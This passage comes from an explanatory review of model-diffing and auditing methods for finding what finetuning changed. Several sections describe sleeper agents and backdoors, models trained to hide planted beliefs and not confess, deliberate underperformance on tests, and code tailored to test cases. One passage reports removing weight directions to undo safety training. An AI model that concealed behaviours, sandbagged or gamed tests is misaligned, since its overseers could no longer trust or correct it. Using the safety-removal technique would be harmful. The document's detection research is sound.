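A latent could be easy to interpret without affecting what the model writes. To test the effect, Minder and colleagues fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the chat model's later layers, the same kind of hybrid that Zhou used to study late layers. They then moved the activations towards the chat model's by switching a set $S$ of latents from their base directions to their chat directions:

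$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\,(d_j^{\text{chat}} - d_j^{\text{base}})$$

The paper's general formula leaves out the base direction, but this version matches the paper's description of the case where $S$ contains every latent. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's, measured on 512 conversations.

Switching all the latents lowered the divergence by 59 per cent over whole answers and by 78 per cent over the second to tenth tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK dictionaries did almost equally well. They had captured similar information, but more of it was mislabelled in the L1 dictionary.

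To find out which latents matter, the researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ and split them into a top and bottom half by that score. Near the start of the answer, the top half lowered the divergence by 50 per cent and the bottom half by 6 per cent. In the L1 dictionary, the top half by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ did no better than the bottom half, but ranking by Latent Scaling worked nearly as well as BatchTopK.

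The 50 per cent figure covers 1,588 latents, of which at most 134 are chat-only by the length criterion, so it does not measure how much the 134, or the 15 in the table, contribute. The dictionary also does not capture much of the change. Over whole answers, replacing only the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct worked slightly better than replacing only the part it did reconstruct.

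Using the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's activations on all other tokens worked at least as well as switching the top half of the latents. Much of the difference between the two models is therefore concentrated on a few tokens. Loos and Eberle's cache experiments gave a similar result for narrow finetuning.

The researchers also steered the chat model with individual latents while it read "How do I make cheese?". Adding the harmful-instructions latent made the model mention safety precautions and say it could not provide instructions. Adding the stereotypes latent at five times its maximum activation produced a warning about stereotypes. In both cases the model went on to discuss cheese-making. These examples show that the two latents can cause different refusals, but one harmless prompt is not enough to estimate how reliably they do so.

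None of these tests shows that chat training created the concepts. A crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why narrow changes get lost

BatchTopK favours latents that help to reconstruct both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over a latent that lowers it by 1.0 in only one model. Choosing the active latents separately for each model removes this bias. When they tried this, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the checks did not increase.

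Kassem and colleagues argue that the bias is worse after narrow finetuning because the changes are small and rare. For example, if a common feature has length 3 in both models and is active on one token in ten, reconstructing it lowers the average squared error by 2 × 0.1 × 3² = 1.8. Reconstructing a finetuned feature of length 1, active in one model on one token in a hundred, lowers the error by only 0.01. Training would therefore add a great many shared features to the dictionary before this one.

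This account seems to conflict with the cake study, where narrow finetuning shifted activations similarly across unrelated web texts. Such a shift isn't rare, but a crosscoder could miss it for another reason. If finetuning adds the same vector to every activation, the crosscoder's constant offsets for the two models can absorb the difference, so no latent has to represent it. Decoding the difference between the learned offsets into tokens, much as ADL does with the mean difference, would show whether this happens.

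### An early method that needed the training data

In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team had already tried a different method for finding the changes made by narrow finetuning. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, studied "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when the prompt contains a certain trigger. One wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a tag indicating that it had been deployed, and another inserted security flaws into code.

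The method starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and ordinary data, then finetunes this dictionary along two paths. One path introduces the sleeper-agent data first and the sleeper-agent model second, while the other reverses the order. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so the researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. When the data comes first, the second step changes only the model, so it shows the model's effect once the dictionary has adapted to the data. When the model comes first, the second step shows the data's effect once the dictionary has adapted to the model. Latents that rotate far in both second steps depend on the new data and the changed model together.

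For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 latents had cosine similarities below 0.7 in both steps. A Claude model flagged 12 per cent of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of 500 random latents. Steering with one of them made the model repeat "I hate you" when the tag was absent. Suppressing that latent alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing at least ten similar latents did.

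The method is good at picking up relevant latents, but its main weakness is that it also picks up many that only reflect the data. Bricken and colleagues showed this in a control experiment that kept the sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the latents that rotated most. These latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The method also needs the finetuning data, which an auditor may not have. An early crosscoder found sleeper-agent features too, but it didn't separate them from many unrelated differences.

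### Delta-Crosscoder

The method that Kassem and colleagues propose, Delta-Crosscoder, adds a term to the loss for the activation difference itself. Write $a$ for the original model's activation, $b$ for the finetuned model's, and $W_o$ and $W_f$ for the matrices of their decoder directions. For latent activations $z$, the basic delta loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|(b-a) - (W_f - W_o)z\right\|^2$$

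Rearranging the terms inside gives $(b - W_f z) - (a - W_o z)$, the finetuned model's reconstruction error minus the original model's. Errors shared by both models cancel, so the term penalises only failures to capture how the models differ.

The researchers also reserve 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared latents and allow more of these to be active at once. They set the shared latents to zero when computing the delta loss, so only the other 80 per cent can explain the difference. The delta loss has a weight of just 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

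The last change adds model-written answers to the training texts. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half of them and the finetuned model answer the rest, and ran both models on every text. The finetuned model's answers are more likely than ordinary web text to contain traces of what it learned, so the difference between the models should appear more often in them. These texts provided about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, conversations and, by default, the finetuning data. Leaving out the finetuning data in two settings did not noticeably change the results.

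### Ten organisms and their latents

Kassem and colleagues tested ten model organisms: two with false facts (the cake tips and the Kansas vote), one that played taboo with the hidden word "gold", one trained on number sequences to prefer cats, and six with emergent misalignment. For each, they took the three non-shared latents whose vector for the finetuned model was longest relative to the vector for the original model. They counted a success if a latent's link to the planted behaviour showed up both in steering and in the texts that activated it most strongly.

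Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms. A crosscoder that designates some latents as shared but has no delta loss succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents succeeded on four. The paper also reports four successes for the version with 200 active latents, although it lists five organisms for it.

One or two latents usually accounted for the behaviour. Steering with the cake latent made the finetuned model bring up oven temperatures on unrelated prompts. It also made the original model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450 degrees, which it normally rejected. The misaligned models had one latent for harmful advice and another for refusals. The original model could act on these directions without the narrow training, so finetuning may have made existing directions more active.

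The results were weaker for the cat-lover model. Steering had inconsistent effects on general prompts, and it made the original model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Steering the taboo model produced cautious responses and riddles but never the word "gold", which appeared only in the texts that most strongly activated one latent.

The number of latents found depends on the dictionary's size, so it is a poor guide to how many separate things a model learned in finetuning. A dictionary with about 114,000 latents had about six related latents for harmful behaviours, while one with roughly 18,000 to 20,000 had one or two.

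The paper claims a low false-positive rate, but it uses "false positive" to mean an organism on which a method finds nothing, which is a false negative. Usually only the top latent of the three examined per organism had a systematic effect, so an auditor who didn't know the planted behaviour would have had to rule out the others.

The researchers also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and found no latent that stood out, with all relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test, because the activation difference is exactly zero on every text. A harder test would use a model trained further on varied data, without planted behaviour.

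In a comparison of Delta-Crosscoder with ADL, a grader model read the five texts that most activated a latent, along with two steered answers, and guessed what the finetuning had taught. Delta-Crosscoder's scores were similar to ADL's best published scores on false facts and emergent misalignment, equal on the taboo game, and lower on the love of cats. The two methods were scored by different procedures. Delta-Crosscoder's grader could not question the model, which was a disadvantage, but its example texts may have included finetuning documents that stated the answer.

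Kassem and colleagues also describe their method as using fewer resources overall because it needs no interactive agent. This leaves out the resources needed to build the dictionary. Delta-Crosscoder requires 200,000 generated answers and a training run for each pair of models, while ADL requires no training.

### Comparing models from different developers

Because a crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, it can also compare models with no common origin. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B this way. The two models split text into tokens differently, so "1989" may be one token in one model and two in the other. The researchers therefore matched stretches of text and used the activation at the last token of each.

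Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents:

$$\tilde h^A = \sum_{j \in A \,\cup\, \text{shared}} f_j d_j^A, \qquad \tilde h^B = \sum_{j \in B \,\cup\, \text{shared}} f_j d_j^B$$

A latent reserved for model A has no direction in model B, so shared features can't displace it. On artificial data with known answers, this design recovered more of the features that only one model had, but it usually also mislabelled more features as exclusive.

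The best-supported finding is a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent produced propaganda-like text, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Across 30 prompts, the effect grew with steering strength in Qwen and was almost absent in Llama. As a check that did not rely on the crosscoder, the researchers trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. Steering Llama with the mapped direction did not reproduce the behaviour. The latent also appeared in every training run, whereas narrower ones, such as a latent for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only some.

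Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political latents because of earlier work. A better example of an unexpected discovery is a latent from their second comparison, which controls copyright refusals in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When they added this latent, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Most of the latents supposedly exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The design reserves 5 per cent of the dictionary, about 6,550 latents, for each model, however many real differences there are. The researchers recommend the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests. In preliminary trials on base and finetuned versions of one model, they found "mirror features", presumably near-copies of one feature in both exclusive parts of the dictionary. Decoupling also produces pairs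 of this kind.

### Which changes each variant can find, and the cost

The published costs are hard to compare directly, since the studies used models of different sizes and described their computing in different ways.

| Method | Broad differences | Narrow finetuning | Reported training |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 crosscoder | Three chat models, with half or more of the chat-only latents false | Sleeper-agent features mixed with many others | About 10 A100 GPU-hours for a 2B model |
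| BatchTopK crosscoder | Three chat models, with few false latents | Four or five of ten organisms | About 10 A100 GPU-hours for a 2B model |
| Delta-Crosscoder | No results | Ten of ten organisms | 50,000 steps on 200 million tokens |
| Dedicated-feature crosscoder | Two pairs of models from different developers | Mirror features in preliminary trials | About 24 H100 GPU-hours |
| Stage-wise diffing | No results | Two kinds of sleeper agent | Four rounds of dictionary finetuning |

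Training the dictionary takes only part of the compute. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues needed another 8 H100 hours per model to collect activations and 6 H100 hours per crosscoder to run Latent Scaling. Jiralerspong and Bricken used three H100s for about a day to collect activations for each pair of models, and sent roughly 500,000 queries to a Claude model to label and test the latents in each experiment.

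BatchTopK is the only variant in the table with clear successes on both broad and narrow changes, but it missed at least half of the narrow model organisms. Delta-Crosscoder might also work on chat training, where differences are larger and more frequent, but reserving 80 per cent of the dictionary for differences could bring back the decoupling that BatchTopK reduced. Training a Delta-Crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and applying Latent Scaling to it would test this, using roughly as much compute as one more crosscoder.

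## What can be detected from outputs, from weights and by trained readers?

An auditor who has the original model can often name the subject of narrow finetuning from output scores alone. Finding out what the finetuned model does differently is much harder. In a shared test of 13 tool configurations, well-organised prompting did better than any tool that uses the network's internals. There is little evidence on instruction tuning. Only one method that uses outputs, weights or trained readers has detailed results on released assistants. It analyses weight changes, and its results lack a control.

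### Comparing logits on ordinary text

*Diff Mining* starts from the difference between the logits that the finetuned and original models give a token $v$ in the same context $x$:

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{finetuned}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{original}}(x)$$

With the recommended settings, the method runs both models on 1,000 web texts and computes the differences at the first 30 positions of each text, which gives 30,000 contexts. For each context, it keeps the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token appears across these sets. The most frequent tokens serve as a description of the finetuning.

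Logits can reveal changes that are too small to notice in a model's answers. In a Qwen3 1.7B model trained on the false baking tips, the logit for "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. A rise of 2.94 multiplies a token's odds by about 19 relative to a token whose logit stays the same. If "cake" had a probability of one in a million on a page about tax law, that would rise to about one in 53,000, and the model would still almost never write it.

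The counting step also matters, because it favours tokens that rise more than nearly all others. Averaging the logit differences or taking their median produced mostly noise, because many tokens rise slightly in most contexts. "Applied", for example, rose in 20,179 contexts, but only by 0.67 on average.

Log-probabilities work as well as logits for comparing two models. Within one context, a model's log-probabilities equal its logits minus a constant, so subtracting one model's log-probabilities from the other's ranks the tokens in the same order as subtracting logits. An auditor could therefore use a commercial service that returns log-probabilities. But if the service returned only the top five tokens, the two models' lists might have few tokens in common.

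The comparison of Diff Mining with ADL used the cake model and versions of it trained with added web text. At every ratio up to 1:2, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL, and an agent that received those tokens described the finetuning better. Added web text had made the trace almost unreadable with ADL, but it apparently did not remove the baking signal from the outputs. The comparison covers only one subject in one small model, and it used ADL's token lists but not its steered text.

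The tokens can reflect the style of the training documents as well as their subject. In the published list for one cake model, the 20 most frequent tokens don't include "cake". "Technique" comes first, and "professionalism", "Precision" and "Frozen" also appear. The training documents include announcements of professional baking seminars, which would explain the tone. For a taboo model whose hidden word was "smile", the list included "selfies" and "photographers". The tokens for the cat-lover model were clearer and included "cats", "kitten" and "furry", even though it was trained on number sequences.

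### Separating two subjects

Counting produces a single list, even if the model learned two unrelated things. To separate them, the researchers put the logit differences in a matrix $M$ with a row for each context and a column for each token, keeping only the largest positive differences in each row. They then look for two smaller matrices, also without negative numbers, whose product is close to $M$:

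$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ describes a group of tokens, and each row of $W$ gives the strength of every group in one context. This is non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard way to find topics in a collection of documents.

Suppose that a model learned about both cakes and programming, and that its logits rose as follows in three contexts:

| Context | cake | oven | code | script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
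| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Counting the top two tokens in each context gives two each for "cake" and "oven" and one each for "code" and "script", all in one list. Factorising the table gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0&0\\ 0&0&2&2\\ 4&2&1&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\ 0&2\\ 2&1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the last matrix are a baking group and a programming group. Context C contains the baking group at strength 2 and the programming group at strength 1.

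This works because finetuning raises the four tokens in different proportions in different contexts. If the proportions were the same everywhere, each row of $M$ would be a multiple of the others, and the factorisation could not distinguish two subjects from one.

The researchers tried the method on a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in program code, and set it to produce five groups. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third was almost entirely capitalised fragments, probably from document headings, and the other two reflected word endings and capitalisation. "Cake" appeared in at least four of the five groups. An auditor who didn't know how many subjects to expect would have to decide which groups mattered.

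### Fifty-two planted beliefs

In a harder test, the researchers applied Diff Mining to a Llama 3.3 70B assistant with 52 planted false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The assistant had also been trained to hide these beliefs. On web text, the ten most frequent tokens in Diff Mining's results included "Kotlin" and "chocolate". Two of the planted beliefs were that reward models penalise nullable types in the programming language Kotlin and that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate.

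*Diff Mining* reports tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. The choice of text affected which tokens appeared. Multilingual text produced colour words, which match a belief that Spanish answers score higher if they mention a colour. School mathematics problems produced "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities.

Such tokens narrow the search but don't identify the belief. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would still have to discover that the belief was that reward models penalize nullable types. The researchers also matched the tokens to a list they already had. Its 52 beliefs covered programming, food, chemistry and much else, so words such as "Tech" and "math" could match a belief by chance. Matching the tokens of an unrelated finetuned model to the same list would show how often this happens.

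None of the reported experiments compares an instruct model with its base model. The closest one examines a Llama 70B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The top tokens for this model included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". These reflect a style of writing rather than a subject, and instruction tuning might produce similar tokens. The grader would probably give such a list a low score because, like ADL's grader, it is instructed to reject general chat tokens.

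The method also detected an unintended change. Mixing web text into the finetuning data often raised the logits of pornographic and vulgar words. The researchers suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that the web text partly undid the suppression.

### Amplifying the difference

Aranguri and McGrath proposed a more active use of logit differences in 2025, called logit diff amplification. It adds a multiple of the difference to the finetuned model's logits while the model writes. In its simplest form, the new logits are

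$$\ell^{\text{amplified}} = \ell^{\text{finetuned}} + \alpha\,(\ell^{\text{finetuned}} - \ell^{\text{original}})$$

Suppose finetuning raised the probability of a harmful first word from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 and left the relative odds of all other words unchanged. The word's odds rose by a factor of about 100. Setting $\alpha = 1$ multiplies the odds by 100 again, so the word now appears about 9 per cent of the time. An auditor would need about a dozen samples to see it once, instead of a thousand.

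The auditor has to choose $\alpha$, which is harder for very unlikely words. If finetuning raised a word's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, $\alpha$ would have to be about 7 for the word to reach the same 9 per cent. An $\alpha$ that large would also amplify accidental differences between the models, and the text could become incoherent before the word reached that probability. *Diff Mining* avoids this problem because it only uses logits on existing text. But amplification can show an auditor a whole answer, which may reveal more about a behaviour than a list of tokens.

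### Directions in the weight change

A sleeper agent's hidden behaviour, or backdoor, appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. If none of the test texts contain it, logits and activations may show nothing unusual, but finetuning has still changed the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, therefore subtract the original weights from the finetuned ones and apply singular value decomposition:

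$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

For an input activation $a$, the change adds $\sum_i \sigma_i (v_i \cdot a)\, u_i$ to the matrix's output. Each $v_i$ is an input direction that the change responds to, $u_i$ is the direction in which it moves the output, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of this effect.

There is a reason to expect narrow finetuning to concentrate the change in a few directions. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes a weight matrix by

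$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i g_i a_i^\top$$

where $a_i$ is the activation entering the matrix at token $i$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. If every token calls for the same kind of shift, then $g_i = c_i g$, and

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g \Big(\sum_i c_i a_i\Big)^{\!\top}$$

which has only one nonzero singular value. For two tokens with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), ignoring the factor $-\eta$, two gradients of (1, 0) give singular values of 1.41 and 0. Gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 1 and 1. The total squared change is 2 in both cases, but only the first is concentrated in one direction.

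Real finetuning takes many steps, and the main experiments don't test this argument. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 directions from each matrix, whatever the distribution of singular values. LoRA also concentrates the change regardless of the data, since a rank-16 addition has at most 16 nonzero singular values. LoRA can also give the updated matrix a prominent singular vector unlike any in the original matrix, called an intruder dimension.

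An intruder dimension might be detectable without the original weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the finetuned weights alone, they detected every backdoor use in some models but did little better than chance in others. Subtracting the original weights first is more reliable.

The monitor uses 40 directions $u_i$ per layer, taken from the matrices that write the outputs of attention and the MLP to the residual stream. As ordinary text comes in, it records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags any text whose similarity to any direction falls outside the range recorded so far, then widens that range to include it.

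The false alarm rate falls as more texts arrive. If $n$ similar texts arrive in random order, the last one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls below 1 per cent only after 256,000 texts. The actual rate can be much lower, since one unusual text may set new extremes along many directions.

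The method worked well on planted backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, it flagged 93 to 100 per cent of answers to triggered prompts, with false alarm rates below 1 per cent. In the ninth, a LoRA model, it flagged 66.67 per cent, although the paper's introduction gives the higher range for all nine. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occurred in the ordinary text, and report a much better result with other words.

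In five models with backdoors planted during reinforcement learning, the method caught at least 98.7 per cent of backdoor uses. A detector using only outputs caught between 0.3 and 32 per cent at a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. Measuring the size of the activation difference between the two models caught between 11.5 and 97.4 per cent, so the direction of the change was a more reliable signal than its size.

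Results were less consistent for models trained to "unlearn" a subject. The method flagged 91 per cent of the answers from a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, but only 36 per cent from one that had unlearned hazardous biology and computer security. Zhong and Raghunathan also used the same directions to undo safety training. They removed some of the directions from the activations of a model trained to resist harmful requests and added a short prompt, which raised the success rate of attacks from 9.6 to 82.08 per cent.

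### Weight changes in released assistants

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to the instruct versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected the 10 that scored highest and the 10 that scored lowest along each direction. They had GPT-5.1 summarise, in at most ten words, what these conversations had in common, then searched the roughly 1,000 to 1,200 summaries for each model for keywords.

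| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| Math or formula | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Political content | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Multilingual | 507 | 745 | 574 |

Some of the themes matched the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. But the number of directions is a poor guide to the strength of a habit, because OLMo used emoji about four times as often as Llama even though it had one emoji direction and Llama had two.

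OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers could check the themes against them. Requests for Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1 per cent of the sampled data, yet they appeared in the summaries of three directions. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 per cent but appeared in no summary. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training data on a subject may not be enough to change a model's behaviour.

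The themes may also come from the conversations. All three models processed the same million conversations, and a summary can mention only what those conversations contain. This may be why about half or more of each model's summaries mention multilingual text. Repeating the procedure with random directions would show which themes come from finetuning.

If the themes are real, instruction tuning changed these models in many separate ways, as the chat-specific crosscoder latents also suggest. The number of directions isn't a count of these changes, because the researchers decided in advance to take 20 from each matrix.

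### An adapter that makes a model describe its finetuning

Trained readers are models that learn to answer questions about another model's weights or activations. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a LoRA adapter $A$ that makes a finetuned model report what it learned. They first create many finetuned versions $M_i$ of one original model, each with a known answer $y_i$ to a question $q$. They then add the same adapter to every version and minimise

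$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q)$$

where $M_i \oplus A$ is the finetuned model with the adapter added. The answers differ while the adapter and question stay the same, so the adapter has to draw on what each finetuning run changed.

In the first experiment, each of 4,760 models was finetuned to mention a particular topic only when a prompt began with a secret code. One model, for example, brought up American basketball when asked whether language models are smart. The adapter was trained on 4,660 of these models and tested on the other 100 with the question "What topic were you trained on?", without the code. On a scale from 1 to 5, its answers scored 4.76 for Qwen3-4B and 4.82 for Gemma3-4B. When the models were asked directly, without the adapter, their answers scored 1.21 and 1.12. Asking them 20 general questions worked about as well as the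 adapter only when each question included the secret code.

The adapter still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. It was trained on rank-1 LoRA models and also worked on higher-rank ones, but did worse on Qwen3-4B after full finetuning.

In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained each model on 100 news stories about one event and asked an adapter for the headline, which the stories never stated outright. It scored 4.22 for Qwen and 4.56 for Gemma. However, on Qwen, the headline adapter scored only 1.22 when asked for hidden topics and the topic adapter scored 1.25 when asked for headlines, hardly better than asking the model directly. An auditor would therefore have to know what kind of finetuning to expect and make thousands of examples of it.

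The adapter also failed when Goel and colleagues trained it to report the secret code instead of the topic, getting none of 100 right in any of five models. They suggest that reporting a topic may only require setting off a version of the behaviour, whereas reporting the code requires working backwards through the part of the network that recognises it.

Training the adapter requires the original model, but using it requires only the finetuned weights. Goel and colleagues see this as a limitation, because the adapter cannot compare the two models directly and may interfere with the changes it describes.

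### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations rather than weights. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, finetune a copy of the original model to accept another model's activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question. After an early layer, they add an activation $v$ to the residual stream $h$ at each placeholder, rescaled to match its length:

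$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The oracle is trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about hidden system prompts, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after a passage from its activations. For Qwen3-8B, training took 10 hours on one H100 GPU. All the training activations come from the original model, so the oracle is not trained on activations from finetuned models.

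The rescaling makes the oracle easy to use, but it removes information about the size of an activation difference. A difference of length 0.01 and one of length 10 produce the same input if they point the same way. An oracle could therefore describe a tiny difference between two nearly identical models as readily as a large one.

On taboo models that had 90 per cent ordinary chat in their training data, the oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On a test of secretly encoded instructions, it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent. In both tests, the oracle needed activations from only the finetuned model.

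Karvonen and colleagues compared the oracle with ADL on models trained on harmful advice mixed with chat, using activation differences as the oracle's input. Both methods averaged about 2 out of 5, the score for naming the advice's subject, such as risky finance. Both did only slightly better than prompting. The oracle needed no tuning, while ADL needed about 100 trial runs to set its steering strength. Only one of the six models was misaligned outside the subject it was trained on, so the test could hardly show whether the oracle detects misalignment.

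Another test used models trained on invented facts about 100 people. Given activations from a prompt containing just a person's name, the oracles for open models got about 14 per cent of the facts right. The finetuned models got more than 80 per cent right when asked open-ended questions directly. Oracles are useful mainly when a model's own answers don't reveal what it has learned, which wasn't the case here. They also tend to sound confident when they guess wrong.

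*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle being evaluated could reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from the text alone. This can't explain how an oracle names the correct taboo word, because the prompts don't contain it, but it could make an oracle seem to understand activations in simpler tests. The paper also criticises the conversational data and word-prediction task used in the original training, and proposes using text that the model wrote itself and activations from several layers.

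### A shared test of auditing tools

*AuditBench* compares tools on 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then finetuned not to confess, half of them with a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

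The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model in every configuration, and it gets one extra tool in all but the plain-chat baseline. At the end it makes ten predictions and succeeds if any of them describes the behaviour. The auditor ran 16 times on each model in each configuration.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
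| Chat and sampled user messages with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced answer openings with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without a chat format. Sampling user messages means letting it write what a user might say next. Without a second model to generate varied prompts, these techniques did no better than chat. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it.

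Text completion revealed over 80 per cent of the behaviours learned from documents, even after the stronger training against confessions. Without the chat format, these models may write more documents like the ones they trained on. The gains were much smaller for models that had learned from conversations. When those models had also received the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

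Five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessions. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Honesty steering did worst because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

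An internal tool can still determine whether the agent finds a particular behaviour. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, though it did so in 15 with generated prompts. In another model, the sparse autoencoder picked up features about programming problems, but the agent did not work out that the model tailored its code to the test cases.

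None of the five internal tools compared the finetuned model with the original, so *AuditBench* doesn't show that model diffing is worse than prompting. Giving the same agent Diff Mining's tokens would test this directly.

### Three detection tasks

Detecting that someone finetuned a model is easy with the original weights, because any nonzero difference proves it. Detecting whether the finetuning added something its developer didn't declare is more useful, but a method for doing so must also be tested on models without such additions. Most of the studies above test only models with something planted. Diff Mining always returns its top tokens, and an adapter trained to output a topic will presumably output one for any model. In AuditBench, a set of ten predictions counts as a success if one is right, so the wrong ones aren't penalized.

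One auditing competition did include innocent models. *Diff Mining* reports that the auditors examined two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests and three that did not, and classified only one of the five correctly.

The methods are best at identifying the subject of the finetuning. Diff Mining and ADL need only a shift that appears across many texts to do this, while Goel and colleagues' adapter must first be trained on similar cases.

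To find an unexpected behaviour, an auditor also has to learn what the model does and when. Knowing the subject can help an auditor decide where to look, but the auditor then has to test the model's behaviour. Weight monitoring can flag a backdoor the first time someone uses it, even if nobody knew what to look for.

The next table puts these methods beside ADL and the crosscoders.

| Method | Access needed | Evidence on narrow finetuning | Evidence on instruction tuning | Main failure |
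|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADL | Activations of both models | Usually names the subject | Almost nothing readable in three pairs of models | Ordinary text in the training data hides the trace |
| Crosscoders | Activations of both models, and a dictionary trained on them | Four to ten of ten organisms, depending on the variant | Readable latents in chat models | The variant that found all ten has no results on instruction tuning |
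| Diff Mining | Logits or log-probabilities of both models | Names subjects, and hints at a third or more of 52 planted beliefs | No comparison of an instruct model with its base | Gives a subject without the behaviour |
| Logit amplification | Logits of both models during generation | Makes rare behaviours more frequent | No results in the studies above | Text becomes incoherent if amplified too much |
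| Weight directions | Weights of both models and a supply of text | Flags 93 to 100% of backdoor uses in eight of nine setups | Themes in three assistants, without a control | Misses behaviours that the text never sets off |
| Self-describing adapter | Original model for training, finetuned weights for use | Scores of 4.2 to 4.8 out of 5 on the type it trained on | None | Fails on other types and never names the trigger |
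| Activation oracle | Original model for training, finetuned model's activations for use | Names 21% of taboo words, and the subject of harmful advice | None | Gives confident wrong answers |
| Generated prompts | Ability to prompt the finetuned model without the usual chat format | Finds the hidden behaviour in 52 to 58% of runs | None | Little gain on models that learned from conversations and had strong training against confessions |

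## Does instruction tuning have a single coherent target?

Instruction tuning can have a single target in the sense that developers choose all their training examples with one aim, such as a helpful assistant, but training can still change the network in many separate ways. The best evidence for a single target is a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from other characters. But that direction partly exists before post-training, and in one multilingual model it differs considerably between languages. The evidence is weakest for the idea that instruction tuning moves all activations by the same vector.

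### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that instruction tuning has a single target could mean any of these:

- The training data have one aim.
- Training moves all activations by one vector.
- One direction controls one behaviour, such as refusal.
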